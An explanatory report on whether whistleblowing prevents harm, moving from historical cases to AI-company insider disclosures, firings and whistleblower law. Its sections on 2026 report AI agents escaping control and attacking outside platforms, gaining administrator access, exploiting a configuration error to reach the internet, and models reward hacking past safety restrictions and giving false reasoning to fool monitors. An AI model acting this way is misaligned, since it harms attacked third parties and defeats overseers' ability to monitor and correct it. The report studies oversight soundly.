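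In a second call that evening, Thiokol's engineers presented evidence of damage to O-rings on earlier flights, and the company recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still opposed the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

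The managers closest to the engineers didn't believe the warning, and the people above them, who decided to launch, never heard it. The commission judged it "highly unlikely" that those people would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody can test this, and the commission made the judgement knowing how the flight had ended. But it suggests that the engineers might have stopped the launch if they could have warned the decision-makers directly.

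NASA had listed the O-rings since December 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After more O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the bar for six flights in a row. Aldrich didn't know about the bar or the waivers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that both engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely. If she is right, a better way to reach top managers would have helped less, because for years the people below them hadn't thought there was an emergency to report.

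Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, testified that a contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but this time his team found itself trying to prove that it was not. The team couldn't, because it had no tests at such low temperatures. An insider worried about an untested AI model would face the same difficulty unless the company's rules required those who wanted to go ahead to prove that the model was safe.

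Some safety systems let workers bypass their managers. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, assembled more than a million tips to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. About 22% of the agency's inspections begin with a tip. The worker doesn't have to be right, because an inspector can go and look. But this depends on inspectors being able to recognize a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, and having rules that prohibit it.

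### How late can a warning be?

The drug company lawsuits lasted 4.9 years on average, and one lasted nine. That's slow, but most of the harm from a long-running fraud may still lie ahead when someone exposes it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful lawsuits over false billing of Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people. For each group, he compared spending on the suspect treatments with spending on similar care that the lawsuits didn't involve. The defendants paid $1.9 billion in settlements, but Medicare saved about $18.9 billion in the first five years after the suits began, because doctors and hospitals billed less for those treatments.

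These were among the largest successful cases, so an ordinary lawsuit probably achieves less, but they are good evidence that disclosure can lead to large-scale correction. A shuttle launch is different because all the harm comes at once, so a warning that arrives a day late is worthless. An unfriendly AI escaping human control would be more like the launch. If a company used weak safeguards for several years before building such a system, the situation would be more like Medicare fraud, and a slow disclosure could still help.

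The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a secret project can last even after insiders expose it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in 1972, as the Soviet Union was joining a treaty that banned such weapons, its leaders decided to create new ones with genetic engineering. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the programme employed more than 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists.

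The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, didn't leave until October 1989. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, identifies him as the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes. For 17 years, thousands of scientists had known at least part of what was going on, and none had given the West a comparable account. If each had decided independently, even a tiny chance of any one defecting would probably have produced a defector sooner. But they all lived under the same police state, and even senior staff weren't cleared to know about the top-level decisions.

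Pasechnik said that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Both governments believed him and privately put pressure on the Soviet leadership. Yet the programme did not officially end until more than two years later, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992, some months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States that autumn, after Yeltsin's order, and described the programme in much more detail.

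It is hard to say how much credit the defectors deserve. In *Biohazard*, Alibek linked the reduced danger to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Biopreparat also lost more than half its scientific staff after 1991. It is not certain that the work ended. Zilinskas believes that parts of the offensive programme continue in Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book of the same name, quotes a passage from the book that leaves the question open. Pasechnik had reached some of the most powerful people in the world, but the decision to close the laboratories was Moscow's.

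### A tower in Manhattan

The repair of the Citicorp tower in New York is probably the best-known case in which an early warning worked. The 59-storey building stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, the year after it opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, learned that builders had bolted joints he had expected them to weld. He calculated that diagonal winds could break the joints. He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down came about once every 16 years, assuming the storm also cut the power to a device that reduced swaying.

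LeMessurier told the bank's leaders, and they agreed to repairs almost at once. From August to October, welders attached steel plates over the joints at night. Almost nobody outside the project knew until Joe Morgenstern described it in *The New Yorker* in 1995.

Almost every circumstance favoured this warning. The person who found the flaw had designed the structure, so he could recognise the danger and others had reason to believe him. The bank owned the tower and wanted it to remain standing. It could fix the problem without giving up the building, and no rival bank gained anything during the repairs. By contrast, a company that heeds a warning about a dangerous AI model may have to give up the model, or at least let a competitor get ahead.

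Even here, it is uncertain how much harm the repair prevented. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later modelled a building of this kind and questioned whether diagonal winds were the more dangerous ones. The repair may have saved thousands of lives, or been a sensible precaution against a smaller risk than LeMessurier feared.

### Deterring wrongdoing before anyone reports it

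If managers expect an employee to expose them, they may behave better from the start. Several studies have looked for this effect by comparing companies before and after changes in the law made whistleblowing safer or more profitable.

Since 2011, the Dodd–Frank financial reform law has let the SEC offer whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies where state laws already rewarded whistleblowers with companies where such rewards were new. If rewards deter fraud, the federal programme should have had more effect on the second group. At those companies, scores that estimate the risk of fraud fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. But the scores are based on patterns in company accounts, so the fall could partly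 mean that managers had found ways to cheat that the scores miss.

Workplace injuries are harder to hide than falsified accounts. From the 1970s, American state courts began to forbid employers from firing people for reporting illegal conduct or claiming compensation for an injury. The number of states with such a rule rose from 15 in 1980 to 42 in 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injury rates in states that had adopted the rule with those that hadn't yet. Adoption reduced injuries by 11 to 13%, starting the following year. Laws passed by state legislatures had a less consistent effect, and reduced injuries more where employers faced large penalties for breaking them.

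*Does Whistleblowing Protection Save Lives?* (Yeboah, Gerged and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 60 countries between 2003 and 2023. Stronger protection for whistleblowers was associated with injury rates about 23% below the average. Countries and companies that protect whistleblowers probably care more about safety in other ways too. The study used several statistical methods to allow for this, but the American results are more convincing because courts changed one rule at different times in different states.

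Deterrence may be the strongest evidence in favour of whistleblowing, because it concerns harm that never happened. But it takes time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* reports that companies took two to three years on average to respond to state laws that reward whistleblowers. Deterrence also depends on managers expecting a penalty. An employer with an unsafe factory can expect fines and compensation claims if someone reports it, while a developer that takes a lawful risk with a new model may expect little more than bad publicity.

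### When a disclosure helps a rival

Some disclosures speed up development of the technology they reveal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as part of a British team, secretly passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American design. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spying, instead of four.

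Fuchs was a spy and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building the bomb, but like Pasechnik, he gave one state the secrets of another's weapons programme. He told a government that was trying to build a bomb how to do it. Pasechnik revealed the existence and size of a programme to governments that had renounced such weapons, as the United States had when President Nixon ended its offensive programme in 1969.

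An AI researcher could likewise report that a company had skipped its safety tests without revealing how to train the model. Handing over the training methods or the model itself as proof might let another developer build it. That would be worse than leaking only news of the company's progress, because it would also give the other developer the means to catch up.

### Quiet successes and false alarms

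All of these studies and cases make whistleblowing look more effective than it is, because they draw on a biased sample of warnings. Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that came to light. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people whose lawsuits had succeeded, so they didn't hear from anyone who had lost or given up.

Other gaps make warnings from inside look less effective. Eighteen of the 22 drug company insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and 12 of the 22 said the company had dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed. The sample leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, because they had no reason to sue. The Citicorp repair stayed out of the newspapers for 17 years, and an engineer who persuades a colleague to postpone a risky test may leave no record beyond an email.

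Lists of famous disasters also leave out false alarms. People remember the warning about Challenger because the shuttle exploded. To know how much weight the managers should have given it, we would need to count the times engineers objected to a launch and the shuttle came back safely. Managers who stopped work at every objection might never launch anything, and those who have heard many false alarms may find it hard to recognise a real one. A list of disasters can't show how often people act on warnings or how often they should.

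Fraud cases are also an imperfect guide to warnings about dangerous technology. Fraud is illegal, it usually leaves documents behind, and its victims can get money back. A person reporting fraud has to show what happened, while someone who thinks a planned AI system will turn against people has to persuade others of a future danger that experts dispute, and building the system may be legal. The success of fraud cases therefore probably overstates how often such a warning would be believed or would reach anyone with the authority to act.

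A written safety pledge can make an employee's warning easier to prove. If a company promised to run a particular test before using a model and then skipped it, an employee only has to show that the company broke its promise, not that the model is dangerous. There may be documents that prove it.

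## What have insiders at AI companies disclosed, and what changed afterwards?

Since 2023, insiders have accused AI companies of misleading directors, protecting secrets poorly, silencing former staff and testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. Some disclosures led companies to change contracts or policies, but none has stopped a publicly known training run.

Most of the known cases come from OpenAI. This may be because it had more to disclose than its rivals, or because its staff talk more freely and reporters follow it more closely.

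Some insiders warn of a specific danger or wrong by reporting it to someone who could act on it. Others leak confidential information to people the company hasn't cleared to have it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to safety. A public resignation or an open letter may contain no new facts, in which case the public learns only that a well-informed person is worried. The table lists the main cases, though some fit more than one description.

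| Date | Who told whom | Kind of act | What followed | Did training or release slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI executives told the board that Sam Altman was dishonest | Private warning | The board removed Altman, who returned within five days | No sign of it |
| 2023–24 | Leopold Aschenbrenner told directors that OpenAI's security was weak | Private warning | OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak | No sign of it |
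| May 2024 | Jan Leike told the public that OpenAI neglected safety | Resignation | OpenAI set up a safety committee | No, OpenAI began training its next model |
| May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo told the public about OpenAI's exit contracts | Public disclosure | OpenAI dropped the terms | No |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff asked companies for a "right to warn" | Public criticism | OpenAI welcomed debate | No sign of it |
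| Before July 2026 | Two OpenAI employees told executives that it was not monitoring tests properly | Private warning | Executives reportedly put the schedule first | No |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon told the public that the race could end in catastrophe | Resignation | Two chief executives endorsed a slower pace | No clear link |
| Summer 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang pressed OpenAI on safety | Internal criticism | OpenAI fired them, alleging mishandled information | No sign of it |
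| November 2026 | More than two dozen people told Axios about unreleased models | Leak | Both companies defended their precautions | No new pause |

### The board that removed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Head Topics' *OpenAI's Boardroom Conflict*, but gave no example.

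Much of what the directors knew came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied much of the evidence. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

Unlike most whistleblowers, these insiders were senior, and the directors believed them and had the authority to stop anything the company was doing. But more than 700 of about 770 employees sided with Altman and signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned within five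 days, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The episode was probably not mainly about dangerous AI. News reports said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, but other reporting disputed that the board had received such a letter. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

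Whatever their reasons, the directors had asked employees to accept a serious accusation against a chief executive most of them liked. They gave employees no evidence, and many employees were soon to have a chance to sell shares. There is no public sign that OpenAI delayed a model as a result.

### OpenAI's critics in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. By his account, he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and shared it with board members after a serious security incident. OpenAI gave him a warning for sharing it.

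In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also says managers told him they had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. In June it appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board, but nobody has shown that the memo influenced the appointment.

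Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Within two weeks, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman was a member. The criticism may have led OpenAI to create the committee, but it didn't stop the company from starting to train its next model, which VentureBeat reported was happening at the time of the announcement.

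Daniel Kokotajlo had more success. He left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would build AGI responsibly. In its exit papers, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. That left him free to talk about the agreement, which people who signed could not mention.

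The news site Vox exposed the terms in May. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI removed them from its exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce them. But in June, Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported that it was unclear whether some people were still bound by them.

OpenAI's decision to drop these terms is the clearest correction that an AI insider has brought about. Journalists had the contracts, so OpenAI could hardly deny what they contained. It also had little to lose by dropping the terms, whereas keeping them would have angered current employees, who would face them when they left. The change made it easier for people to criticise OpenAI, but it didn't require the company to alter or delay any model.

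On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that stop staff from criticising a company over risk
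- an anonymous way to report dangers
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who speak up

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Later that year, it published a policy on raising concerns.

In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton complained that the letter's signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The criticism is fair, although the signatories were partly protesting against confidentiality agreements.

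Kokotajlo did give the *New York Times* one specific example. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting the required approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this but confirmed it after the article appeared. By then, the tests were long over and GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year.

In July 2024, two months after GPT-4o's public release, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Senators then asked Altman about the company's safety and employment practices in a US Senate letter (2024).

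About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic. Each departure drew attention to the problem but also removed someone who might have noticed the next danger or argued against it internally. Kokotajlo told Fortune there was already a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI.

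In 2025, former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in over the company's plan to restructure in a way that would end its non-profit's control. They argued that the plan would break a duty owed to the public and strip the two officials of their power to oversee the company, Fortune reported.

Within weeks OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The former employees had revealed few secrets, and other groups were campaigning too, so they don't deserve all the credit. But they had appealed to officials who could block the plan, which gave them more leverage than an open letter to the company would have.

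### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

The most promising opportunity to prevent an accident came in 2026. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, months before its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October, which cited the *New York Times* and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

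These two employees apparently reached the people who made the final decision with months to spare, which the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch never did. If the report is right, the executives understood the warning but prioritized the schedule.

OpenAI built a new monitoring system only after the attack. In late October, it said the system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the July events. That is an easier test than a live one, because the engineers already knew what had happened. Still, it suggests that the kind of monitoring the two employees wanted might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's 31 August letter to Congress about the incident didn't mention that anyone had warned the company.

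### What victims and investigators found first

Outsiders, not OpenAI's employees, seem to have first revealed most of its agents' escapes. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it began, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. Modal Labs, another affected company, told Reuters that an OpenAI model had exploited vulnerable code on its platform, Common Dreams reported.

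In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two other critics of OpenAI describe another incident, which involved a German-language wiki. OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

Hugging Face and Modal Labs had evidence on their own computers and, unlike OpenAI's employees, did not have to fear retaliation from a boss there. State officials also had legal powers that employees lack. According to the California complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Victims and journalists had described only a few of those incidents.

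But outsiders mostly find the damage that reaches them. Hugging Face's engineers could not have known that employees had warned executives in the spring, what the executives had answered, or which new model designs OpenAI was considering. People trying to prevent the next accident need that sort of information more than another list of hacked websites.

Outsiders are even less likely to discover harm an AI does inside the company. The California complaint describes one such case, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

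### Resignations and letters in 2026

Some of the year's disputes had little to do with AI escaping control. In February an OpenAI researcher quit over plans to put ads in ChatGPT, and the company fired a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT write erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused the executive of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

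In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean...* (2026), they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown. The letter is hard to call whistleblowing because managers signed it too, but it does show that many insiders and some of their bosses already agreed about the danger.

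Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September. He said he didn't want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself, and warned that such systems could spiral out of control, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. His warning spread widely online. Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed.

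The timing alone is weak evidence that Coxon was responsible, because the Hugging Face investigation had come out only days before he resigned, and he said it had shaken him. Amodei also gave other reasons. Coxon may have made it easier for chief executives to say what they already believed. He revealed no hidden test result or broken rule when he resigned, so Anthropic had no particular project to stop.

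David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI, also went public with his concerns when he left in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...* quotes an unnamed former OpenAI safety employee who wanted the industry to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, so that no single machine failure or human error could cause a tragedy. Managers can act on this criticism of how a company works without abandoning a model, but there is no public evidence yet that they have.

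### Three dismissals on 1 October

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety or alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. They had been trying to preserve developers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it can sometimes reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't do. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author.

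Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s later reporting, describes how the dispute developed. In the summer of 2026, workers at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included Pachocki.

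By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before giving Greenblatt a copy.

Korbak knew Greenblatt through a different project. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

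On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway and began looking for the source of the leak.

Company investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 pm and fired them.

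The researchers say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and they describe different reasons:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

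On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, keep its models open to monitoring and set clear rules for how staff may work with outsiders, but they didn't ask it to stop training.

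OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said they had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not specify what it was. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising them. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

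Some facts favour OpenAI. Someone had given a journalist what appeared to be confidential information about a model, and that information could help a rival build a more powerful one. Self-deleting messages also destroy the record that might prove who is telling the truth. A company may have legal reasons not to publish everything it knows about former employees.

The researchers' account is more specific, however. OpenAI has not publicly identified any document they passed on or anyone who received one. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That is plausible, but an investigator could still reasonably ask what the messages contained.

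Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, and he compared the case with Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI's record is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show what these three people did. Both sides may also be partly right, since a company might punish a troublesome employee for a real but minor breach that it would have forgiven in someone else. To test this, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treats other staff who use Signal or talk informally to evaluators, and OpenAI hasn't published that.

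The dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns, whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Small changes in each person's willingness can matter a lot. If 20 people know about a danger and each one's independent chance of speaking up falls from 5% to 2%, the chance that anyone does falls from 64% to 33%.

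Koch and the other critics emphasise the timing. In September Altman had called giving outside evaluators the same access as employees "a great idea", and OpenAI had signed a White House accord that included outside checks. It fired the three researchers two days after signing. They had feared that OpenAI might withdraw from the arrangement, but it didn't. It later said it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

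Anthropic gave METR similar access but told employees not to share details of model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. The fired researchers were most worried about architecture. Evaluators who can't learn about it from the company will have to rely on what they can observe in the finished model, or on an employee willing to break the rules.

The 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer their questions, including what the three had shared and with whom.

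### The employees who spoke to Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae, their main claim is that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The sources said these models were far more capable than any public model, and that researchers had not found reliable ways to control them.

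Two technical problems worried the insiders. The first involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for completing tasks. More capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward, even if they had to bypass safety restrictions. The second was that models were showing less of their reasoning, and sometimes gave false reasoning that would satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that if developers kept making models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

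Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another option was to use future models only internally, but as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The Axios report is strong evidence of alarm inside both companies, because more than two dozen people at rival companies are harder to dismiss than one disaffected employee. It is weaker evidence about what any particular model can do, because readers can't tell who the sources are, how many have seen the models themselves or how many repeated the same colleague's opinion. Axios also didn't report what share of employees held each view.

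The Axios report also casts some doubt on the claim that the October dismissals silenced everyone. People were still talking less than eight weeks later, though Axios may have interviewed some of them before the dismissals, and most of the OpenAI employees who know something may have refused to talk. If staff come to think that talking anonymously to journalists is safer than talking openly to an authorised evaluator, OpenAI could end up with more leaks and fewer useful warnings.

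Anthropic said it was willing to slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Neither company announced that it would stop releasing models.

Politicians reacted quickly. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had led the October letter, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*.

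### Has an insider's disclosure stopped a training run?

There is no publicly known case of an AI company slowing development because of an insider's disclosure. Companies that slowed down in 2026 gave other reasons. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

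These decisions must have depended on insiders too, since someone had to notice the configuration error or run the safety test and then tell a manager. Few people would call this whistleblowing, because it is part of an employee's ordinary job. It may be the most effective kind of warning, because the company has asked for the information and employees don't have to risk their career to follow their conscience. But it works only while managers want to know, and the two employees who complained about monitoring before the July attack seem to have dealt with managers who didn't want to wait.

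Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic about pressure from staff and the public. He argues that it has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. Many employees want to do the right thing, and companies fear that staff who think they work for the bad guys will leave. In one of his examples, Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of a proposed federal AI bill after critics attacked a leaked draft.

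OpenAI's retreat over exit contracts supports Wiblin's argument, but so far companies have mostly made concessions that were minor compared with giving up a frontier model. Employee pressure also depends on staff wanting the same thing. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless their chief executive was reinstated, and he was back within days. No comparable group has threatened to quit unless a company stops training a model.

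As in other industries, the public record could miss warnings that quietly worked. For example, an employee's objection might have led Anthropic to delay its training run. The company has explained the delay but hasn't said who first called for it. Confidentiality rules also hide failed warnings, and nobody outside the companies knows how many employees saw a danger and said nothing.

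## Which AI whistleblowers does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish certain disclosures, which reduces the fear of dismissal that keeps some insiders quiet. United States law best protects employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities or a manager. It gives less protection to employees who report a dangerous but legal training run, and almost none to those who tell a newspaper. European Union rules cover more people and sometimes allow them to go public, but they too depend on a breach of the law.

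### When a dangerous project breaks no law

No federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI. Congress has protected them one industry or subject at a time, passing statutes for railway workers and food packers, for example, but not for AI researchers.

State law fills part of the gap. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where Labor Code section 1102.5 applies to all employers. It bars them from retaliating against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employees who turn out to be mistaken are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred.

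But many dangerous things are legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, then releases the model and misrepresents the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who reported the company beforehand couldn't be sure that section 1102.5 applied.

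Bullock and Arnold expect this to happen often because the law lags behind new technology. The file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and American courts were still deciding in 2005 whether its successors were legal. The gap is wider for unfriendly AI, since no American statute makes it illegal to train a model above a certain level of capability.

### What California added for frontier developers

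California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law protects only "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify. An engineer who keeps the computers running probably wouldn't, and neither would an outside contractor.

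The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

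- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last of these describes an unfriendly AI fairly well, but the definition leaves out other dangers. LawAI criticised an earlier draft for not covering a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the final law does not cover it either. It also excludes the cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example, which would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, unless they hurt more than 50 people.

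A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report. Before the Challenger launch, a channel like this could have taken the O-ring problem past the managers who waived it, though it would have taken more than one night.

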